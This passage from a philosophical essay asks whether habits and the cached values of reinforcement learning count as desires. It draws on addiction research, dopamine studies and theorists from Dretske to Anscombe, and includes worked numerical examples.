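The dispute has consequences for how people judge addicts. On Arpaly and Schroeder's view, blame depends on what an act reveals about the agent's intrinsic desires. A review of their book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discusses their comparison of someone who leaves small children in a freezing car overnight to take cocaine with someone who does it to watch a football match. Both are to blame, but most people think worse of the football fan. That difference is hard to explain if the addict wants cocaine more than anything else.

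Arpaly and Schroeder argue that an addict's desire for the drug is weaker than her behaviour suggests. Much of the behaviour comes from habit, and the drug also inflates her reward system's expectations, which produces cravings out of proportion to the desire.

A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a drug brings a reward of 3, but its direct effect on dopamine keeps the prediction error from falling below 2. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first dose raises the cached value of taking the drug from 0 to 1.5. The true gap between reward and expectation is now 1.5, but the drug makes the error 2, so the second dose raises the value by 1, to 2.5, and every further dose adds another 1.

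| Dose | Value before | Reward | True gap | Error with the drug | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 3 | −0.5 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 3 | −6.5 | 2 | 10.5 |

The cached value of an ordinary food with a reward of 3 would level off at 3. On the reward theory, the addict's desire corresponds to the reward of 3, and the cached value of 10.5 measures her habit and her inflated expectation.

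The reviewer, Pober, finds neither part of the answer convincing. People can often stop a tic once someone points it out, whereas knowing about an addiction does little to weaken it, so addiction doesn't behave like pure habit. Habit doesn't generally excuse people either, since habitual cruelty is no better than any other cruelty. Cravings may just be how a strong desire feels when it is unsatisfied. He adds that on his own theory the inflated expectation *is* the desire, so the addict wants the drug very much, and any excuse for her must have another source. The calculation can't settle this dispute, because both sides accept it and disagree about which of its numbers to call desire.

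Henden (2012), in *Addictive actions*, also explains addiction by habit, but without the reward theory. He takes a desire to be a state that moves a person by presenting something in a favourable light, and he thinks habits can produce action without one. His example is taking the usual route to work, which he regards as intentional even though no prior desire or decision explains it. A familiar cue can activate the goal without the person noticing, which is one way to understand the woman's turn towards her old office.

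For Henden, compulsion is a habit that the agent has trouble controlling. An action is compulsive if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. It belongs to a pattern of behaviour that the agent regularly repeats in characteristic circumstances.
2. An inclination to act in that way drives it.
3. The agent would have kept acting in that way even if she had wanted only to refrain, had judged it better to refrain, and had made an effort that would have been enough for a normal person with equally strong desires and inclinations.

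The last condition makes stopping hard but not impossible, and there is good evidence that many addicts can stop. Henden describes a programme that gave cocaine addicts vouchers for drug-free urine tests. The vouchers grew in value with each week of abstinence and fell back to the lowest value after a failed test. In an early trial, about 70 percent of patients in the programme stayed abstinent for the first five weeks, compared with fewer than 20 percent of those in traditional counselling. Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction between compulsion and choice*, note that anaesthetists and airline pilots who face random drug tests, and dismissal if they fail, are remarkably good at quitting.

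The agent at the lever plausibly meets the first two conditions, but it can't judge that refraining would be better, or try to refrain. It also stops after three unrewarded presses. On Henden's account, then, its pressing is a habit but not a compulsion. Habits as Henden describes them also differ from cached values. The inclination behind an addict's behaviour may amount to a general instruction to take drugs now, which leaves her to work out how. If her dealer moves away, she can find a new one, whereas a cached value for visiting him would only lead her back to his old address.

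This flexibility is a problem for Henden's claim that such behaviour can occur without desire. An addict who will do whatever she thinks will get her the drug has just the disposition that Smith calls a desire. Henden can deny that she desires the drug only because his definition of desire requires a favourable view of the object. He notes that Richard Holton interprets the same evidence as a split between what addicts desire and what they judge to be good. Holton's description seems more natural for the addict who plans her day around the drug.

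### A pull that is neither desire nor habit

Much of Henden's evidence comes from the neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, who distinguish "liking" from "wanting". "Liking" is the positive response to a reward, such as pleasure. "Wanting" is a pull towards a reward, often triggered by a cue such as the sight of a syringe. People normally "want" what they "like", but different brain processes produce the two. Berridge and Robinson argue that repeated drug use sensitises the process behind "wanting" without changing "liking", so an addict may feel a growing pull towards a drug she enjoys no more than before.

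Richard Lamb and colleagues gave former addicts access to injections of morphine or cocaine too weak to have any noticeable effect. The participants still took the drugs more often than they took a placebo. They reported no pleasant experience, so they can hardly have been seeking one.

This pull isn't a desire in Henden's sense, because a person can feel it without seeing anything good about the drug. Berridge says that it can become detached from the object of desire and spread to unsuitable things. A dispositional theorist might still count it as a desire when it guides a flexible search for the drug, but then the disposition, not the pull alone, makes it a desire.

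"Wanting" also differs from a habit, which ties a situation to a particular action. "Wanting" makes a cue or a reward attractive and can draw the animal towards it in new ways. It can also change without any new experience of the reward, as it did in the rats that were drawn to a salt cue as soon as they lacked salt. *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) applies the distinction between cached values and prediction to learning about cues as well as actions. *When will's wont wants wanting* (Dayan, 2021) lists the distinction between liking and "wanting" separately from the one between model-based and model-free control. "Wanting" could therefore draw on either cached values or prediction.

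A rat that presses partly from habit and partly from desire may also feel this pull, if the lever has become attractive as a signal for food, but the agent in the example has only the stored value for pressing. Because Henden treats the pull as the start of a habitual action, his evidence from "wanting" doesn't show that habits in the psychologists' sense explain addiction.

### Desires that feel good or look good

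Other theories explain desire in terms of feeling or evaluation. On a simple pleasure-based theory, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case and displeasure when it seems not to be. On an evaluative theory, to desire something is for it to appear good to the person. Graham Oddie and Dennis Stampe compare this to perception, because something can look good to a person who believes it isn't.

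Peter Railton's account, as Lauria and Deonna describe it, combines evaluation with learning. When someone desires a thing, she looks forward to it. She can then compare her anticipation with how satisfying the thing turns out to be, and so learn what to desire, much as she corrects her beliefs when events contradict them. A person with a mere urge is inclined to act but doesn't see the object in a positive light.

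A cached value is an urge that changes with experience, so it meets only half of Railton's account of desire. After the illness, the agent expects 8.75 from pressing, gets no reward and lowers its expectation. But it doesn't look forward to any particular outcome or see pellets in a positive light.

Lauria and Deonna wonder whether Railton's desires are motivations based on evaluations or compounds of the two. His account suggests that the positive light matters, even if the learning works without it, because the evaluation is what the person learns to correct. Someone who looked forward to a quiet holiday and found it dull can conclude that she doesn't like quiet, whereas the agent at the lever can learn only that pressing is worth less than it was.

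*Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers's summary of part of his 2025 book on the explanation of action, defines a desire as a representation of an action or outcome with pleasure built into it. When a person choosing a restaurant imagines the meal, her brain's valuation networks respond with some degree of pleasure or displeasure, which becomes part of how she represents the meal. The pleasure can be unconscious. It carries information about how good the meal would be for her, in the broad biological sense, so a desire can be mistaken.

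Because the definition covers actions as well as outcomes, it gives a cached value the best chance of counting as a desire under any theory based on feeling. On this account, pleasure is a magnitude that carries information about value, and so is the cached value of 8.75. If that value were built into a representation of pressing, the agent would desire to press, and after the illness that desire would be mistaken. If the value only triggers the movement, which is all a look-up table requires, it is closer to what Carruthers calls the motor urge, an automatic push to act that is part of a desire and leads to action unless something inhibits it.

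Carruthers also distinguishes desires from goals, which he thinks many philosophers confuse. The woman driving towards her old office may therefore have had it as her goal for a few minutes without any pleasant thought of it, and so without desiring to be there.

Many philosophers would object that Carruthers has the order backwards, because pleasure comes from getting what one wants and so can't be what wanting consists of. He replies that people take pleasure in finishing an onerous task without wanting that moment to continue or another such task to begin. His account also avoids a problem for theories that treat desires as beliefs about what is good. Rats seem to want to escape cats, but they presumably have no concept of goodness. They don't need one on his account, because pleasure can track what is good for an animal without the animal thinking of it as good.

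Döring and Eker raise a harder problem for the evaluative theories. They say someone can want to go to the kitchen for a drink without representing this as good in any way. If they are right, the lack of a favourable view doesn't show that the agent at the lever has no desire. But unlike the agent, the person in the kitchen would look elsewhere if the tap stopped working.

### Trading desire for reward and value

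Julia Haas gives the theory most favourable to cached values. In *Reinforcement learning*, she proposes that to desire something is to attribute reward or expected value to it, below the level of conscious thought. Reward is how desirable a state is in itself, whereas expected value is the total future reward, which cached values estimate. Drinking coffee is rewarding, while grinding the beans has expected value because it leads to the coffee. Haas sees covering both cases as an advantage over Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, which covers only what people want for its own sake.

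On this definition, the agent at the lever desires to press it, because it attributes an expected value of 8.75 to pressing, even though it no longer desires pellets. The definition therefore counts what Arpaly and Schroeder call a habit as a desire in its own right.

But people usually want means for the sake of ends. Someone who grinds coffee beans wants to grind them in order to drink coffee, and she stops if she finds that there is no water. If Haas is right, the agent wants to press without wanting anything in particular from it. Haas could answer that the value of pressing did come from the pellets, even if the agent kept no record of them. That explains how the agent acquired its desire, but it leaves out the end for which people ordinarily want a means.

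In her contribution to The Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*, Haas makes the bolder suggestion of replacing the notion of desire with reward and value, which would remove the problem. She applies this to Donald Davidson's story of a man who remembers in bed that he hasn't brushed his teeth. He thinks it would be better to stay where he is, but he gets up and brushes them anyway. On Haas's account, his planning system favours staying in bed and his habitual system favours brushing. As in Daw and colleagues' model, the more reliable system takes control, and in a situation this familiar that is usually the habitual one. He can therefore act against his own judgment of what is better.

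This is a better explanation than saying that his desire to brush his teeth must have been stronger. It would also apply to the woman in the car, whose habitual system had predicted accurately on that road for six years. But it can't entirely replace talk of desire. When her passenger asks whether she wants to go to the office, he needs to know where she is trying to get to so that he can decide whether to point out the turning. He would learn little from hearing that one of her systems assigned the turn a high value, because a cached value doesn't include a destination.

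The table shows what each theory implies about the cached-value agent after its illness. Some verdicts are inferences from the theories' definitions, which were written with other cases in mind.

| Theory | The stored value for pressing | The reward system | The whole agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple dispositional theory | The basis of a desire for pellets, and for anything else that pressing brings about | Trains the disposition but is not a desire | Still wants pellets |
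| Dispositional theory with beliefs (Smith) | Not a desire, because no belief connects pressing with a result | Not a desire | Does not want pellets, and has too rigid a disposition to want to press |
| Reward theory (Arpaly and Schroeder) | A habit that an earlier desire trained | Where desires are found, but none for pellets now | Wants only what it represents and counts as a reward |
| Revised reward theory (Pober) | Not a desire without a link to what it predicts | Desires are its expectations that particular things will be rewarding | Does not want pellets, though a rat with the link might |
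| Desire as a state that learns (Railton) | An urge that can learn | Helps correct desires by comparing anticipation with experience | Has no desire for pellets, which it does not see in a positive light |
| Desire as pleasant representation (Carruthers) | A motor urge, unless it forms part of a pleasant representation of pressing | Can supply the pleasure but is not itself a desire | Does not want pellets, and wants to press only if such a representation exists |
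| Valuational theory (Haas) | A desire to press | Attributes the rewards and values that make up desires | Wants to press but does not want pellets |
| Replacement of desire (Haas) | An expected value, with no further question about desire | Described in terms of reward and value alone | Presses because the system in control values pressing most |

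## What a habit stores and what it could be a desire for

Haas counts the agent's stored value for pressing as a desire, and other theorists call it a habit or an urge, but the agent has that value only because it is stipulated in the example. Real habits may store no value at all. *Theory-Based Habit Modeling for Enhancing Behavior Prediction* (Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues, 2021) connects Edward Thorndike's two laws of learning to an ongoing dispute. His law of effect is that animals repeat what has brought them reward. His law of exercise is that doing something in a situation makes an animal more likely to do it there again, regardless of the outcome. If habits follow only the law of exercise, they contain no estimate of reward, so a theory that identifies desires with such estimates can't count habits as desires.

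### Learning by repetition alone

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, built a model in which an action becomes habitual simply because the agent keeps taking it. For a single action, their update has the same form as the value update:

Value: Q(new) = Q + a(r − Q)

Habit: H(new) = H + b(c − H)

H, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the strength of the habit of taking that action in that situation. The term c is 1 if the agent took the action and 0 if it did something else, and b is a learning rate. The reward, r, doesn't appear in the habit update.

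The two rules give different results when someone repeats an act that no longer benefits them. Suppose a woman always presses the button that closes the lift doors at work. Pressing it used to save her time, and its cached value is 8. Then an engineer disconnects the button. She presses it on her next four rides but not on the fifth, because her hands are full. Both learning rates are 0.5.

| Ride | What she does | Reward | Cached value | Habit strength |
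|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | | | 8 | 0.5 |
| 1 | Presses | 0 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 2 | Presses | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 3 | Presses | 0 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 4 | Presses | 0 | 0.5 | 0.97 |
| 5 | Stands still | 0 | 0.5 | 0.48 |

If checking her phone were worth 3 to her, a woman guided by cached values would stop pressing the button after the second ride. A woman guided only by repetition would keep pressing it, and each useless press would strengthen her habit. Standing still on the fifth ride halves the strength of the habit but leaves the cached value unchanged.

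An animal that learned only by repetition would be bad at finding food, because it would repeat whatever it happened to do first. Miller and colleagues therefore add a second system that chooses by value, and the habit learns from every action, whichever system chose it. *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, by Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, describes a simulated agent with both systems. For the first 1,000 trials, action A brings reward half the time and action B never does. Then the odds reverse. The value-based system soon favours B, but the habit switches much later, after the agent has begun to choose B consistently.

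The model in *Habits without values* reproduces the failure of habits to respond to outcome devaluation. But cached values also fail to respond to it, so this result doesn't distinguish the two accounts. The later chapter adds that brain signals that fit model-free learning overlap heavily with those that fit planning, and occur mainly in regions that goal-directed behaviour depends on. It proposes that model-free learning and planning belong to a single value-based system, and that habits are separate from it. If that is right, the cached-value agent is a poor model of what psychologists call habit, and conclusions about the agent's desires may not apply to an overtrained rat.

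### A dopamine signal that tracks actions

Repetition learning needs a signal of its own. The gap c − H measures how far an action departs from what the habit predicted, and neuroscientists call it an action prediction error. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, looked for it in mice. A mouse poked its nose into a central port, heard a burst of mostly low or mostly high tones, then had to choose the left or right port to get a reward. A fluorescent sensor tracked dopamine release in the ventral striatum and the tail of the striatum.

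In the ventral striatum, dopamine followed reward, as the standard theory of reward prediction errors implies. In the tail of the striatum, it rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recorded hemisphere and hardly responded to reward. The rise shrank as the mice learned the task, and it was smaller when a mouse had made the same choice after the same sound on the previous trial. When the experimenters replaced a familiar sound with white noise, the rise for the same movement became larger again. Rewards that were bigger or smaller than expected made no significant difference. Changes in the mice's speed and turning angle could not explain the pattern.

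The researchers then used light to trigger dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as the mice made a choice. The mice came to favour that choice over a session, but the stimulation didn't make them favour it on the trials when it was delivered, so the dopamine seems to have affected learning and not the movement under way. Stimulation when the outcome arrived had no such effect. The mice also didn't come to prefer a place where they received the stimulation, which suggests it wasn't rewarding.

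In a computer model, a system that learned only from action prediction errors never mastered the task because it kept repeating its early random choices. A value-based system could learn alone, but it learned faster with the repetition system added. The model also predicted that control would pass from the value-based system to the repetition system, and results in mice supported this prediction. Silencing cells in the tail early in training had no significant effect on choices, but the effect grew once the mice were choosing correctly more than about 65 percent of the time.

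This is good evidence that a mammal's brain can strengthen an action without registering its value. It doesn't show that habits in general work this way. The mice earned rewards throughout, and Greenstreet and colleagues rely on earlier models to link their signal to insensitivity to devaluation. They also saw dopamine responses to threats in the tail of the same mice, so dopamine there doesn't respond only to actions.

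The evidence in people is mixed. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2024) varied how often participants chose an option separately from how much reward it gave, and in another task offered no external reward at all. More frequent choice in training produced stronger habits at test. These habits were only weakly related to the value-based measures of habit used by other researchers, but they were also unrelated to the habits participants reported in daily life. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (Wagner, Frölich and colleagues, 2026), 60 people practised a repeating sequence of key presses, with only 600 milliseconds for each press. Occasionally they could choose between two keys, one rewarded 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent. A model in which the pull of the sequence grew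 with repetition fitted their choices better than one with a constant pull. Participants also suppressed the habit when it led to the worse key.

However, *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* found that more repetition did not make people respond more habitually, though it did make their responses feel more automatic. *(How) Does Affect Influence the Formation of Habits in Exercise?* found that how much people enjoyed an exercise class predicted how automatic attending it became, but how often they attended did not. But the participants had attended only seven times on average, which may be too few for repetition to matter.

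### What a value-free habit could express

Under Haas's definition, a habit without a stored value can't be a desire. The simple dispositional theory could still count it as one, but the theory would have the same trouble with the click of the lever.

A value-free habit can still originate in a desire. Greenstreet and colleagues point out that the actions an animal repeats are usually ones it first took in pursuit of value, so the habit preserves the results of that pursuit. The woman first pressed the lift button because she wanted the doors to close, and repeating that choice made it a habit. But she would have formed the same habit if a colleague had told her to press the button each morning and she had never cared about the doors. In that case her habit wouldn't have begun in a desire for the doors to close, and we couldn't distinguish the two cases by the habit's present strength.

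Repetition habits are a bigger problem for the claim that a present desire backs the habit. If a person loses interest in an outcome, disappointing results can eventually lower the action's cached value, but a repetition habit gets stronger each time the person takes the action, whatever the result. A change in what the woman wants can therefore weaken her habit only by getting her to do something else in the lift. Some other part of her has to do that, so any backing comes from her ability to step in, not from the habit.

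### Pellets for sugar water

Suppose, though, that a habit does store a value. The lever agent's 8.75 came from pellets, but sugar water worth 10 would have produced the same number. Let the agent go on pressing until the value reaches 10. An experimenter then replaces the pellets with sugar water, which is also worth 10. On the next press,

prediction error = 10 − 10 = 0

The agent learns nothing from the switch to sugar water, because the sugar water is worth 10, the same as the stored value, so the error is zero. The agent presses as before, and after a thousand more presses its stored value is still 10. If the sugar water had been worth only 6, the error would have been −4, but a stale pellet worth 6 would have produced the same error.

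A planner that expected a pellet would have been wrong about what was coming, even if it valued the drink just as much. Real brains may register such a change too. *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors* reports that the pattern of firing across a small group of dopamine neurons in rats indicated which sensory event the animal had mispredicted. On the standard view, described in *The Dopamine Prediction Error* (Nasser, Calu and colleagues, 2017), the dopamine signal carries only the quantity of value. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) reports that dopamine release also followed errors in predicting cues that had no value. Rats, then, are not pure cached-value learners. But this doesn't show that their habits record outcomes, because Costa and colleagues measured dopamine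 in the nucleus accumbens and the dorsomedial striatum, whereas the lesion studies connect habit with the dorsolateral striatum.

The pellet is still the natural candidate for what the pure cached-value agent wants, because pellets built up the value and the click of the lever did not. The value would stay at 10 if the experimenter silenced the click, but it would fall if the pellets stopped and nothing replaced them. Learning therefore gives us a reason, which the simple dispositional theory lacked, to say that the agent wants the pellet rather than the click. But it gives us no reason to say that the agent wants the pellet rather than sugar water, or to pick one of the thousand later presses as the point where it stopped wanting pellets and began wanting sugar water.

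The stored number estimates reward, which the pellets and the sugar water have in common, but this doesn't show that the agent wants reward as such. An estimate of something need not be a desire for it, just as a shopper who compares two coats by their price in pounds isn't trying to get pounds. The agent also does nothing else for the sake of reward, not even try a second lever that gives more.

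The agent stores a value for pressing, so pressing itself might be what it wants. A man who hums because he wants to hum has what he wants once he is humming. But the agent pressed successfully three times after the pellets stopped and then gave up, so pressing alone didn't satisfy it. A repetition habit fits this interpretation a little better because each press sustains the habit, but in that case the agent assigns no value to pressing.

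That leaves the possibility that the stored value is a desire for nothing in particular. People sometimes feel that they want something without knowing what. But a restless person who goes for a walk may recognize that this was what she wanted, and stop looking. The agent at the lever can't recognize anything as what it was after, since pellets and sugar water leave it in exactly the same state. Taken by itself, the value is best described as the strength of a tendency that has no object, and only something outside the value could give it one.

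### Dretske: the past supplies the object

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the philosopher Fred Dretske looks to the history of reinforcement to find what a desire is for. He distinguishes what triggers a movement from what made the agent respond to that trigger with that movement. The sight of the lever triggers a press, but it triggers pressing rather than grooming because past presses brought pellets. Dretske takes the behaviour to be the whole process in which an inner state produces a movement, so explaining the behaviour means explaining why the state came to produce that movement.

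On Dretske's account, a desire for pellets is an inner state, such as hunger, in which pellets reinforce what the animal does. If that state now causes pressing because pressing brought pellets, the animal presses for pellets. It doesn't press for the click, because the click never reinforced anything. Dretske doesn't extend this account to innate reflexes, which an animal has because of its ancestors' history rather than its own learning.

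On his account, if two agents each store a value of 10, the one trained with pellets presses for pellets and the one trained with sugar water presses for sugar water, even though they are alike inside. After the change of outcome, the pellet-trained agent would presumably come to press for sugar water gradually, as sugar water replaced pellets in keeping the value up. A repetition habit has a purpose only indirectly, because reinforcement selected the actions that repetition then strengthened.

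The main objection is that the past explains how the agent acquired its tendency, but not what makes it press now. An agent that had the value 10 by accident, with no history, would press in the same way. Dretske can answer that history is the right explanation of why the agent presses instead of grooming, just as the wiring explains why a switch turns on the light and not the fan. This is a fair answer about what the tendency is for, but it doesn't show that the agent has a present desire. After the illness, pellets no longer reinforce anything the agent does, so by Dretske's own definition it no longer desires them, yet it goes on pressing. His account gives the tendency an object, which the tendency can keep after the desire has gone. In this sense, the woman's turn at the junction was for getting to the office even on her day off.

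### Cushman: desires that nobody had

*Rationalization is rational* (Cushman, 2020) starts from the opposite assumption, that a habit involves no belief or desire about its results. People rationalize when they act first, then work out what beliefs and desires would have made the act rational, and then adopt them. Cushman cites an experiment in which Sharot and colleagues tricked participants into thinking they had chosen one of two holiday destinations. People who believed they had picked Greece came to like it more. Cushman argues that rationalizing is useful because habits, instincts and social norms contain information that reasoning lacks. The resulting desire is a "useful fiction" because it didn't cause the act but may help the person act well later.

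Cushman gives two reasons why a habit could hold information that reasoning lacks, even though both draw on the same experiences and rewards. A person may have forgotten, or never noticed, the facts that shaped the habit. The habit may also reflect how useful an action has proved for reaching a reward that is too many steps away to plan for easily. In his example, a tennis player habitually rushes to the net after serving. When she explains this to herself as a way of catching her opponent off balance, she gains a new goal, to serve and volley, that she can use in planning other points.

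The inference resembles Bayes' rule, which combines how plausible each explanation was beforehand with how well that explanation predicts the act. Suppose a man returns to an office after some years away, and his hand goes to the third button on the drinks machine. The button's label has worn off. Before pressing it, he would have given a probability of 0.4 that he had used that button because he wanted coffee, 0.1 that he had wanted tea, and 0.5 that neither was true. The chance of his hand going there is 0.9 if he had wanted either drink and 0.1 otherwise.

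| Explanation | Before | Chance of the press | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He wanted coffee | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| He wanted tea | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| He wanted neither | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The press is strong evidence that the button gave him something he wanted, but coffee is still exactly four times as likely as tea. That ratio comes from what he already knew about his tastes, because the habit contains no information about which drink it was, just as the stored value of 10 contained none about the pellets.

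Critics of Cushman have objected that he doesn't identify any habit that people would benefit from rationalizing. The tennis player probably knew why she was running to the net. When a habit misfires, treating it as rational can make things worse. Cushman mentions someone who switches on the light from habit in a room where a baby is sleeping. If that person concluded that he wanted the room bright, he would be adopting a mistake as a goal. Cushman replies that rationalizing only needs to help on average, and that a person making a sensible inference takes account of what he already believes, including that the baby is asleep.

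Even if he is right about the benefits, a desire that someone constructs after acting can't be what the act expressed. Some philosophers would resist this because they think desires are just patterns that make behaviour predictable, with no further fact about whether a desire was really there. But the tennis player's behaviour follows different patterns before and after she explains her habit to herself. Before, the habit only makes her rush to the net when she serves. Once she has the goal, she can pick a serve that gives her time to get there, or stay back against an opponent who lobs well, and those choices do express something she wants.

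## Habitual action as intentional action

Most spectators would say that the tennis player runs to the net on purpose, even before she explains her habit to herself. If they are right, a habitual action can be intentional, and it may then seem easy to conclude that the action expresses a desire.

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle wrote that an action done from pure habit "is one that is not done on purpose", and he contrasted habits with intelligent capacities. Kalis and Ometto (2019), in *An Anscombean Perspective on Habitual Action*, think that Ryle was contrasting two kinds of habit and used the word only for the mindless kind. Bill Pollard also holds that habitual action is automatic, in that the agent does not deliberate about whether to act. But acting without deliberation need not be mindless. The thesis *Habits in Action* argues that people who act from habit often act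 rationally without acting for reasons.

Habit must involve more than a lack of deliberation, however, because skilled people often don't deliberate either. A cyclist who corrects a wobble doesn't first ask herself whether to do it. *The spontaneousness of skill and the impulsivity of habit* treats habit and bodily skill as different kinds of disposition, which make actions automatic in different ways. In *Out of Habit*, Santiago Amaya credits Christos Douskos with distinguishing them by saying that someone exercising a skill attends to how she is doing what she intends, while someone acting from habit is largely free of that concern. The woman on her way to her sister's steered through traffic with skill but took the old turn from habit. Claims about skill, such as Hubert Dreyfus's claim that experts can act without representing a goal, may therefore not apply to the turn.

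### Reasons that work unconsciously

The standard story of action, on which a desire and a belief cause whatever a person does on purpose, fits habits badly. A familiar situation seems able to trigger a habitual response by itself, and when habits are strong, people's stated intentions predict their behavior poorly. Peter Railton and Nomy Arpaly try to save the story by allowing that people can act for reasons unconsciously. Railton (2009) describes jazz improvisers and skilled basketball players as exercising a pure form of agency without deliberating. In his view, they act for reasons as long as an unconscious process "of the right kind" makes them respond to those reasons. Arpaly (2000) requires the mechanism behind an act to embody some awareness of what is good about the act, even if the agent can't use that awareness in deliberation at the time.

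Kalis and Ometto object that we have no independent evidence of these unconscious attitudes in the cases where we would like to call a habit intentional. They also think the proposal can't rule out accidents. In Donald Davidson's example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his grip would rid him of both. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire caused the movement that satisfied it, but he did not let go on purpose.

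Davidson held that in ordinary action, unlike in the climber's case, a desire works through a course of practical reasoning. Other causal theorists require the agent to represent her plan, or to endorse her reasons as reasons. Kalis and Ometto point out that Railton's habitual agents do none of this, so Railton can't use these requirements to distinguish them from the climber.

He may not need them. Amaya discusses another diagnosis, from John Bishop, that does not mention awareness. In the climber's case, the content of the intention does not shape the movement it causes. If the climber had meant to lower the man gently, the same nervousness would still have made him let go. A basketball player's movements, by contrast, change with what she is trying to do, so they are not accidental even if she never thinks about them.

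Kalis and Ometto give a harder case, in which a woman who reaches for her running shoes at nine every morning does it again the day after seriously injuring her knee. She probably still wishes she could run, and a causal theorist can say that this wish moved her hand. But if she had resolved overnight to go swimming and still reached for her running shoes at nine, her intention would not have shaped what she did. Habits in the psychologists' sense do not respond to short-term changes of this kind. Railton's account therefore works best for his musicians and athletes, whose performances Douskos would count as skill, and worst for the habits that raised the problem.

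### Knowing what one is doing

Kalis and Ometto prefer to give up the standard story. They follow Elizabeth Anscombe, whose *Intention* (1957) identifies intentional actions as those for which it makes sense to ask the person why she is doing them. She can answer without observing herself. Someone who leans against a doorbell without noticing can only reply that she didn't know she was ringing it. If she then sees her elbow on the button, she knows she is ringing it, but only as a bystander would, and she still has no reason to offer.

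What an agent knows in this way usually has a structure of means and ends. A cook takes an onion because she is chopping onions, chops them because she is making risotto, and makes risotto because she is preparing Christmas dinner. She can also go through the series in reverse to say how she is preparing the dinner. For Anscombe, understanding one's action in this way is already practical reasoning. The cook doesn't have to rehearse the steps beforehand or keep them at the front of her mind. Her knowledge lasts as long as the action does, so the lack of prior deliberation no longer counts against treating habitual actions as intentional.

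If someone asks the woman with the injured knee why she is reaching for her shoes, she may answer that she wants to go running. Kalis and Ometto say that she is then acting for a reason, even if she decided yesterday to rest. Perhaps she has changed her mind, or needed the question to remind her of the decision. She may be surprised when she remembers her knee, but the situation surprises her, not her action, since she knew all along that she was reaching for her shoes.

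This describes the episode better than the causal account, because it doesn't depend on a hidden fact about what moved her hand. But it relies heavily on her answer, and people often invent explanations for what they do. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, people chose among identical pairs of stockings and then explained their choice by differences in quality. Kalis and Ometto reply that these people were wrong about the stockings and about the psychological causes of their choice, but not about what they were doing, which was picking the pair they thought best. They also make the broader claim that agents can't be mistaken about the means and ends of their own actions, because what someone is doing intentionally depends on what she takes herself to be doing.

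If that is so, her answer helps make her action intentional, and we can't also use it as evidence that a desire produced the action. Suppose the woman says "to go running", remembers her knee, and puts the shoes back without regret. She had an aim for a few seconds, but we can't tell from her answer whether she wanted to run or only took up the aim that goes with those shoes at that hour.

The driver's turn might or might not have been intentional, depending on how she would have answered if asked why she was turning. Kalis and Ometto would call it intentional if she would have said "to get to the office" and then groaned, but not if she would only have groaned. They accept that some habits involve no practical knowledge. They also use "habit" broadly, for any response that doesn't depend on explicit deliberation, working memory or effort, so the habits they count as intentional may not be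 the ones that fail the devaluation test.

### The pull of the familiar

In *The Force of Habit*, William Hornett (2023) asks what the force is when people act "from force of habit". He argues that someone can deliberate and still act from habit, contrary to the common view that habits move people by bypassing deliberation. He begins with a case from Douskos in which Helen, who always stays at the same London hotel, learns that others are cheaper. She thinks it over and chooses her usual hotel because she has grown attached to it. Hornett finds the case inconclusive, since her attachment might explain the choice whether or not it came from a habit.

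He thinks a case of his own is stronger. Clyde is a boss with a habit of firing someone whenever he is angry. One day he loses his temper, stops to consider whom to fire, and picks Alex, the employee he dislikes most. Clyde's habit explains why he fired Alex rather than leaving him alone, and his deliberation explains why he fired Alex rather than anyone else. A full explanation of this single action includes both.

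Hornett proposes that the force of habit is a feeling of familiarity. Someone who has often done a thing in a certain situation knows what to expect from it, so it is a safer choice than an untried alternative. This gives her some reason to do it again, though other reasons may outweigh it. The feeling makes her aware of this reason and inclines her to act on it, usually before she has deliberated. For example, Helen feels drawn to her usual hotel, steps back to consider the alternatives, and then decides to go along with the feeling. The feeling need not be pleasant, because a routine can seem stale and still draw people back.

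The proposal also covers habitual actions that are mistakes. A woman who takes out her own keys at a friend's door has a mistaken feeling that this is the familiar thing to do there. The driver's mistake is less clear. Turning at that junction was familiar to her, so her feeling was mistaken only if it represented the turn as familiar on a day off. Hornett describes the feeling as diffuse and mostly in the background of experience, so it may not be that specific. This vagueness also makes it hard to check whether the feeling is present every time someone acts from habit.

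If Hornett is right, the driver turned for a reason of her own. But it was a reason to take the usual turn, and she could have had it without caring about being at the office.

### Habits that serve no purpose

David Owens (2017), in *Habitual agency*, argues that a person can act intentionally from habit even when she sees nothing good in the act. He rejects the view, which he attributes to Joseph Raz, that people act intentionally only if they see some value in what they do. That view has some appeal because we may doubt that a man is acting intentionally if he eats sawdust without expecting to enjoy it, benefit from it or even relieve his craving.

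Owens answers with two cases. Chris arrives at a beach in his swimming trunks and finds almost everyone naked. He is proud of his body and has no reason to expect embarrassment, but he thinks "I don't go naked in public" and keeps his trunks on. Sarah meets an author who asks what she thought of a chapter she disliked. The truth will hurt him, won't improve the book and may damage her career. She thinks "I'm no liar" and tells him she had some reservations. Both choose what to do without weighing the merits of the choice. Owens admits that habit rarely works alone like this, but argues that if it can, it is "an independent motivational force".

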